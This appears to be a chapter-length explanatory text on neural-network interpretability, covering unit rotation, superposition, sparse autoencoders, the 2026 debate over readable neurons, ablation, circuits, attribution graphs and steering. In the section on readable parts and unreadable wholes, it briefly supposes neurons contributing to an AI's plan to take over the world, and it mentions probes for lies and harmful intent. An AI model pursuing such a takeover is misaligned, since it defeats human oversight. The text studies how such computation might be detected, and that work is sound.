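Network dissection and most feature visualisations examine one unit at a time, whereas TCAV and CRAFT look for concepts along directions that can combine all of a layer's units. A unit is one of infinitely many directions, so examining units makes sense only if networks tend to align concepts with them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated a single unit with those that most activated random directions in the same layer. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units were no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

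### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested this claim in 2017 by rotating a layer. A rotation replaces a layer's units with the same number of new ones, each a weighted combination of the old, and preserves all lengths and angles in activation space. Take the imaginary layer with one unit for snow (a_1) and one for trees (a_2). One possible rotation is

r_1 = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2,
r_2 = −0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2.

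A snowy forest with activations (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and bare snow with activations (5, 0) becomes (3, −4). Neither new unit responds only to snow or only to trees, but the layer has lost no information, because the next layer can recover the old activations:

a_1 = 0.6r_1 − 0.8r_2,
a_2 = 0.8r_1 + 0.6r_2.

The same holds for any number of units. If F(x) is the layer's activations, G is the rest of the network and Q is the matrix of the rotation, then

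G(F(x)) = G(QᵀQF(x)),

because Qᵀ reverses Q. A network that produces QF(x) at this layer and applies Qᵀ before the next one therefore computes exactly the same function as the original.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, then ran network dissection on the rotated units. The number of unique detectors, meaning different concepts that at least one unit matched, fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. The network still worked almost as well once its upper layers were retrained on the rotated activations, with an accuracy of 51.7% against 51.9% for the original.

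The rotation would have made little difference if every direction were equally meaningful, so the result is strong evidence that training had lined up many concepts with units in this layer. A likely reason is that the function max(0, x) is applied to each unit separately, which treats the units' axes differently from other directions.

Szegedy and colleagues may have got a different impression because they looked only at the images with the highest activations. In the snow-and-trees layer, the images with the highest r_1 would probably show snowy forests, which look like a coherent theme. But r_1 is also 3 for the bare snow and 4 for trees without snow (0, 5), so "snowy forest" would describe the new unit poorly.

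Random directions are a weak baseline, though, so some carefully chosen set of directions might still match more concepts than the units do.

The two networks give the same output for every image, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs could distinguish them. The rotation matters only to people who inspect the steps in between, because one version has units they can name and the other mostly doesn't.

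### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

Even without a rotation, many units have no obvious name. The best-known example is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, which responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called it polysemantic in *Zoom In* because cats and cars seem unrelated. They also traced the weights from a car detector in one layer to several units in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs. They suspected the network was storing "car" across these dog units to save space.

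This explanation became known as superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from polysemanticity. If a layer has more features than units, some units must respond to more than one feature, but polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. The rotated snow-and-trees layer has two features and two units, and both units are polysemantic. The right rotation would give each feature its own unit, but no rotation could do that for three features in a two-unit layer.

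### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units can still represent three features if it places their directions 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction. This gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. Applying max(0, x) turns the negative values into zeros, so the layer recovers all three values exactly.

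The scheme works less well when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. These measurements are positive for the right two features, but at half their strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rare. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about 2% of the inputs that contain feature 1 also contain another feature. A layer with hundreds of units can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very fast with the number of units.

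In this example, the second unit has an activation of 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. These features might be as different as cats and cars, and they share the unit only because they fit there without causing many errors. If real networks work like this, it is a mistake to look for a theme among the inputs that activate a unit.

### Learning the directions

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the overlapping directions from the activations alone, without any labels. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the assumption behind it, which is that a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap. For an activation vector a, the autoencoder calculates

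h = max(0, W_e a + b_e),
â = W_d h + b_d,

where W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are learned weights and biases. The list h usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Each column of W_d is a direction, and the matching entry of h records how much of that direction is in the activations. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i h_i.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions or large amounts of them. Training also has to limit the length of the columns. Otherwise, shrinking h and lengthening the columns to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

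Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above. It could represent the activations (1, 0) as d_1 alone, or as 2d_1 + d_2 + d_3, because d_2 and d_3 add up to (−1, 0). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the explanation with one feature. The penalty also makes the feature's strength too low. With d_1 alone, the loss is (1 − h_1)² + λh_1, which is lowest at h_1 = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the learned strength is 0.9 instead of the true value of 1.

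Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to turn a layer with 512 units into over 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal text. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compared learned features with other directions, using a language model to write and score the labels. The features scored higher than units or random directions. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, were highly interpretable, but the rest were hardly better than units.

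Part of the features' advantage could have come from their learned biases. These were nearly always negative, so they filtered out weak activations, which are often noise, while the units in the comparison had no such filter. But the features still scored clearly higher than units and random directions after their biases were removed. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also found that many features in vision models gave clearer visualisations than channels from the same layer.

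### Doubts about the learned features

*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives three reasons why many researchers were disappointed by 2025. Teams that mapped the same model obtained different features, so it was unclear which ones belonged to the model. Features were also vaguer than they first seemed. One that looked like a feature for God might be active on any religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on unrelated text. Finally, simpler methods generally did at least as well as the features on practical tasks, such as detecting lies.

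Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a result of this last kind in March 2025. They trained linear classifiers on a model's activations to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and compared them with classifiers that used features from sparse autoencoders. The feature-based classifiers did worse, especially on prompts unlike the training data, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Linear classifiers, like concept activation vectors, need labelled examples of a concept, so features could still help people discover concepts they hadn't thought of. But the result is some evidence against the idea that features are the units in which the model computes, because if they were, a few of the right ones should be enough to detect a concept the model represents.

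A test similar to the randomisation test for attribution maps reveals another problem. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This may be because text already consists of many rare features, such as particular words, and a random network largely preserves them. A feature that responds to one word can then score well without showing what the network has learned. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but an average score can't identify them.

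### A return to single units

While learned features were losing favour, some researchers returned to units. In language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in an MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, small groups of neurons corresponded to single steps of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state.

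Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to the startup Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026. He wrote that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. In his view, most neurons are readable as they are, and researchers don't need to train a second model to untangle them.

He began with the cat-and-car unit. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his account of opening a familiar grid of images and asking for the first time what one thing they might all share. He decided within seconds that the unit detects a V shape, like the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the unit also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds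 that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

"V shape" is more than a new name for a known set of pictures, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted the flames and pool tables. But "V shape" might be too broad, as "animal" is for the unit that responds to pets. Ruling this out would require checking whether the unit responds as strongly to V shapes in general as to cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

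Cammarata also reinterpreted the car detector that fed into dog units. If the network had stored "car" in those units to save space, something in a later layer should have read the combination back out, but he reports that nothing does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. A neuron first detects one feature and, during training, comes to detect others related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

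If superposition is the explanation, each unit in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things, whereas under recursive generalisation it should respond to a broader category. Cammarata trained versions of GoogLeNet across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader categories in the smaller ones. A small version might have one unit for cars, while a larger one had separate units for many kinds of car.

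Cammarata also changed the design of the network. In the original GoogLeNet, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, he judged 99–100% of that layer's units easy to interpret. If lack of space had caused the mixing, this change should not have removed it. This is the essay's best evidence against superposition in image classifiers, although it relies on his own judgement of which units are easy to interpret.

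### Counting readable neurons

The essay's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count poles instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms,

a = SiLU(g) × u, with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)),

where g and u are different weighted sums of the same inputs, and SiLU is a smooth relative of max(0, x). If g is 4 and u is 2, the activation is about 7.9, and if u is −2, it is about −7.9. The strong positive and strong negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and each can have a job of its own. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

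The 2023 project in which he, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. As thezvi points out, that figure and the new 90% are not directly comparable. The models are different, the new figure counts poles rather than neurons, and "one main job" is a different criterion from the one used in 2023. Counting poles makes a high figure easier to reach, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two successes.

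A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons had just one main meaning. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%. The change of criterion might explain a lot of it, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short label predicts its activations poorly. The labelling model had also improved a great deal since 2023, which supports Cammarata's claim that weak tools made neurons look worse than they were.

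### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For instance, "Do it yourself" counts as a single meaning if a shared history or a chain of associations is enough, but not if the inputs themselves have to be alike.

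Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on such choices. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, so it looks less tidy at lower thresholds. He also asks whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. He doesn't think the exact score matters much, and considers it more important to know why things share a neuron.

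Searching for a common theme until one turns up is risky, because people can find some connection between almost any two things. Cammarata's better examples can be checked independently. In one language model, he found a neuron that was active on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text, which seemed an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr". A theme such as "pointed" leaves much more room for judgement than the presence of "pr" in a decoded address, so its supporters need to predict the unit's responses to new pictures before measuring them.

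### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a perfectly clear meaning. As Hindustan Times reports, explaining some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete understanding. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, but its 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Nobody could check them one by one, and some computations may involve many more than two neurons.

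Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Hilton's is about how much of the whole computation people can explain, while Cammarata's is about whether most neurons have a main theme. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons remains an open question.

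### The evidence since October

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons for each word, and tested three ways its neurons could have been unreadable.

A neuron's few strong activations seem to matter more than its many weak ones, which partly answers the worry that labels describe only extreme responses. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations each time they ran the model, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. However, because 2.9% is an average, the error could still be large on some rare inputs.

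Tigges and colleagues then asked whether each neuron had too many roles to describe. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the activations into "modes" by these causes and effects. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is less subjective than looking for a theme, so it also partly answers Nanda's objection about definitions. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

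Finally, they tested whether written descriptions could predict activations, and had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. A model that read only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, like choosing between photographs from the two extremes. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. That text is a written counterpart of a feature visualisation, and it could be just as unlike normal inputs.

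All of these results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability matters most for unexpected behaviour, so explanations should work on unfamiliar inputs. The post suggests testing them on nonsense text, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

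*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

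In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Their approach explains some apparent mixtures, but it also gives researchers another way to find a single meaning. Researchers can look for something common to a neuron's inputs, like the V shape, or to its effects, like "John". If either is enough, more neurons will count as having a single meaning.

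Neurons have some practical value as they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse-autoencoder features, which neurons might replace, had also done worse than this kind of classifier in 2025.

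Learned features and neurons also overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a set of activations. Many transcoder features matched single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions and the same pattern of activity. The strongest neuron activations alone explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features.

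Retraining the transcoder from a different random start changed the remaining features, so they are less likely to be fixed parts of the network. Someone who inspects only a transcoder could mistake them for such parts. But these features represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did, and someone who inspects only neurons would miss them.

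## Whether the network uses what a unit detects

A unit can represent a concept perfectly without affecting the network's answer. Suppose a layer has one unit for snow (a_1) and one for trees (a_2), and the rest of the network calculates the score for "ski resort" as 2a_1 + 0a_2. The tree unit may have a high IoU and be active in most photographs of ski resorts, but the score would be the same without it. The unit's feature visualisation and label would be the same if the score did depend on it.

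Researchers can test whether a network uses what a unit detects by ablating the unit, or switching it off, and seeing what changes in the output. They can also trace the weights that connect the unit to later ones.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ablated the 512 units of conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. Unit 150 in this layer responds to airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training data had no label for them. Such a unit might help the network recognise runways and hangars, or it might be a by-product of training that later layers don't depend on.

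They forced one unit at a time to output zero, left the rest of the network unchanged and did no retraining. They then measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others, with equal weight on both groups, so that guessing gives 50%. The four units whose removal did most damage to "ski resort" were ones that network dissection had matched with snow, mountains, houses and trees. Next, they removed whole groups of units. They ranked the units on training images and tested the network on separate ones:

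| Units left in conv5_3 | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the fall in accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% means that the share of ski resorts it recognises fell from about 63% to about 7%. Removing 4% of the layer's units therefore made the network miss almost all ski resorts and hardly affected anything else.

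Other classes showed the same pattern as ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class, accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

They also found that units important to many classes tended to match concepts better than units important to one class or none. This is evidence that the network uses many of the units people can name. But ablation doesn't test whether a unit's name is correct, because removing a unit labelled "snow" would do the same damage if the unit really responded to any bright, smooth ground.

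The same units help to explain adversarial examples. Bau and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a ski resort that were too small for people to notice but caused the network to classify it as a bedroom. The activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active, although the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the new one.

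### Removing trees and adding doors

In a network that generates pictures, the units act before the picture exists. A unit that is active wherever a tree appears can't be detecting the tree, but it may be helping to draw it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tested this by forcing sets of units off and on. They defined the average causal effect of a set of units U on a concept c as

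δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, s_c marks the pixels that show the concept, and E is the average over pictures and positions. If trees cover 12% of the pixels with the units on and 2% with them off, the effect is 10 percentage points. A separate vision model marked the trees, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

The 2020 study measured the effect of switching off units in a network that generates church scenes. Without the 20 units that best matched trees, the network produced 53.3% fewer tree pixels over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

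Whether an object could be added depended on its surroundings. When Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at a chosen position, a door appeared if the position was on a building, especially over an existing window. The door's size and style suited the building. The same change produced almost no doors in trees or the sky. The door units therefore cause doors only in combination with other units, which can block their effect.

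A unit can also match a concept well without being needed for it. In a network that generates images of kitchens, the activation of unit 314 predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the network often produced large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can presumably produce them too.

### Are selective units the important ones?

An earlier ablation study had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

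selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated each unit and measured how much the network's overall error rose.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. Their employer, DeepMind (2018), wrote that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret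 but aren't more important. The researchers warned that studying selective units, or constructing the input that most activates a single unit, might be misleading.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment on larger classifiers and also measured the damage to each class. Removing a unit that detects beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23% and for "bedroom" by 15%. An average over 365 classes barely reflects such losses, because a drop of 23 percentage points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

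Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy more on the class each unit affected most. The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will be large partly by chance. As a comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on random directions in the layer, and removing these did much less damage to any single class.

The two studies are therefore compatible for networks with many classes, because a selective unit contributes little on average but a lot to a few classes. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where a loss of 23 points in one of the ten classes would lower the average by 2.3 points. Batch normalisation may account for some of the remaining difference, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and both studies found that it makes individual units less specialised.

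A unit can also match a concept without being selective for any one class. A unit that detects beds, for example, is useful for recognising bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it may not be very selective for any of them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features such as beds.

Neither study could establish whether networks need selective units to learn. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks didn't need to learn selective units and sometimes did better without them. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* found that these units appear in the first few passes through the training data, when they matter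 most, and that suppressing them at that stage made networks train poorly. On this account, the selective units in a finished network are partly left over from early training.

### Reading the connections

Ablation can show that a unit matters to a class, but not how the network uses it. To find out how, researchers trace the weights that connect the unit to others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of features and the weights that connect them a "circuit". Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that understanding a circuit depends on first understanding its units, because a weight between two unexplained units can't be interpreted.

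Their car detector in GoogLeNet is an example. It reads from units in earlier layers that detect wheels and windows, and its weights favour windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of the essay, lists the car body as a third part. A much simplified version of such a unit might calculate

car = max(0, window_top − window_bottom + wheel_bottom − wheel_top − 1).

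For an upright car, window_top and wheel_bottom are 1 and the others are 0, so the result is 1. For an upside-down car, the sum is −3 and the result is 0. Wheels alone also give 0. The weights show a rule for how the parts must be arranged, which a list of photographs would not make explicit.

This is direct evidence, from a few well-studied circuits, for the second half of the familiar account of layers, that networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones. Cammarata has since reinterpreted the next step in the same example, in which the car detector feeds into units for dogs.

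Claims about circuits are easy to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. In the formula above, setting the two wheel weights to zero should stop the unit from responding to upright cars. For units that detect curves, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. The researchers also report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to understand. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

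### Joining pictures to attributions

Following every weight takes too long to explain a single decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* offered a shortcut in 2018 by combining feature visualisation with attribution. Its interfaces show each unit as its visualisation instead of a number, and estimate the unit's contribution to a class score as

contribution = activation × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the score rises with the unit's activation. If a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5, its contribution to "Labrador retriever" is 1.5. An attribution map could only highlight the pixels of the ear. The interfaces can also estimate how much a unit in one layer contributes to a unit in a later one, so a user can work backwards from the class to simpler features.

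These contributions are estimates and can be wrong in the same way as gradient attribution maps. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient is 0 and so is the estimated contribution, even if ablating the unit would lower the score a lot. The article acknowledges that no existing attribution method is clearly right. Its interfaces are best used to suggest which units to ablate.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

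Attribution graphs apply the same idea to language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature helps to predict the MLP outputs of all later layers as well as its own.
2. Put these features in place of the MLPs, which gives a "replacement model".
3. For the prompt under study, add whatever the features got wrong as separate error terms, and fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, at their original values. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
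4. Calculate the effect of each feature s on each later feature t as A = a_s w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all the direct paths from s to t.
5. Delete the features and connections that contribute least to the output.

Because step 3 makes the connections linear, the effects on a feature add up exactly to its input. Step 5 typically removes about 90% of the features and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Without the corrections in step 3, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next word on only about half of the test prompts, although these prompts left out the words that were easiest to predict.

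*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a more direct path also led from Dallas to the answer.

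The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. They had named and grouped the features before these tests. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote the name of a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote a capital's name but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

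The last test is the most informative. Suppressing a feature might make the model fail for many reasons, but an arbitrary disturbance is very unlikely to make it produce the capital of the state that the researchers inserted. That result is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to find the capital, at least on this prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked. They estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then cover only a small part of the computation. The method doesn't explain why the model's attention moves information from one word to another. A graph can also contain a chain of steps that the original model doesn't take, because step 3 guarantees only that the output is the same. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from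 five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, so the evidence for the method no longer comes from only one company.

### Steering

Inserting California is an example of steering, in which researchers amplify a learned feature to change what a model does. In its simplest form, they add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations h:

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. The generator experiments did much the same with units. Bau and colleagues even built a painting program in which a brush stroke switches on 20 units for an object such as a dome, and the generator fits the dome into the scene.

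Lindsey and colleagues used steering to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and amplified one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

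Steering alone doesn't prove that a model normally uses a direction, because a large enough push along almost any direction will change the output. The poem is more convincing because the "rabbit" feature was active without any intervention and because the effect of steering depended on the position where it was applied. The strength of the push also matters. In the Dallas experiment, the swaps that needed a larger push were ones where the inserted features didn't represent a US state, which suggests that these features fitted less naturally into the model's usual steps.

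### Unnatural activations and spare units

Ablation has a similar problem, since it can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. If a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, the later layers were never trained on a value of 0. The network may then fail because the value is unfamiliar, even if it made no use of the differences between 4 and 6. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation, which seems safer, did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. The drop in accuracy depends on the value chosen, so it isn't an exact measure of a unit's importance.

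Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose two units both detect snow, and the score for "ski resort" depends on max(a_1, a_2). The score collapses only when both units are removed, so a researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that snow is irrelevant. Some training methods, such as dropout, make redundancy more likely. Dropout switches off random units during training, which favours copies of the same information, and Zhou and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the damage from removing any single unit.

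Removing groups of units partly solves this problem. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units made almost no difference.

### Necessary and sufficient sets of concepts

In Bau and colleagues' two experiments on ski resorts, removing the 20 units tested whether the network needed them, and keeping only those 20 tested whether they were enough. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define both ideas exactly for concepts. They represent each concept as a direction in a layer's activations z and erase the concept by removing that direction from z. Let b_j be 1 if concept j remains and 0 if it is erased, and let k be the network's original prediction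 for the picture.

- A set of concepts X is sufficient if the prediction is still k for every b in which all the concepts in X remain. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that no longer works if any concept is left out of it.
- A set X is contrastive if erasing some or all of its concepts, while all the others remain, can change the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a contrastive set that no longer works if any concept is left out of it.

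Suppose a network predicts "ship" if its activations contain harbour, or if they contain both sea and boat, and one picture has all three. The abductive explanations are {harbour} and {sea, boat}. The contrastive explanations are {harbour, sea} and {harbour, boat}, since changing the prediction requires removing harbour and either sea or boat. Harbour is sufficient on its own, but no single concept is necessary, so erasing them one at a time would leave the prediction unchanged and suggest that none of them matters.

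The paper calls contrastive sets "necessary", which means that the network needs at least one concept from each set, in this case harbour or sea. A single concept is necessary only if it forms a contrastive explanation by itself, and it then belongs to every abductive explanation.

Checking these definitions directly would take a huge number of runs, because n concepts can be kept or erased in 2^n ways. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original prediction, so one run is enough to check a set. They report evidence for this assumption in their models, but it fails for any concept that counts against the predicted class.

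In one test, "harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships. For others, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the prediction. A single picture can have many explanations. For a ResNet's predictions on pictures of cars, one search found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture. Any one explanation is therefore incomplete, although ten or fewer covered all the pictures in most of the groups tested. Some common explanations look wrong. One of the five that applied to the most pictures of ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

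All of these results depend on how cleanly the concepts can be erased. Suppose the directions for "bay" and "harbour" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a picture's activations point exactly along "harbour" with strength 1. Erasing "bay" by subtracting the part that lies along its direction also reduces the strength of "harbour" to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. One of the paper's three erasure methods is designed to avoid this, but it leaves in place any part of the activations that the listed concepts don't describe, so a set of concepts that is "sufficient" under this method may be sufficient only in combination with that remainder.

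Another method rebuilds the activations entirely from the listed concepts. In the VGG networks, the rebuilt activations had lost something the networks relied on, so the prediction often changed before anything had been erased. The researchers therefore could not use the method there.

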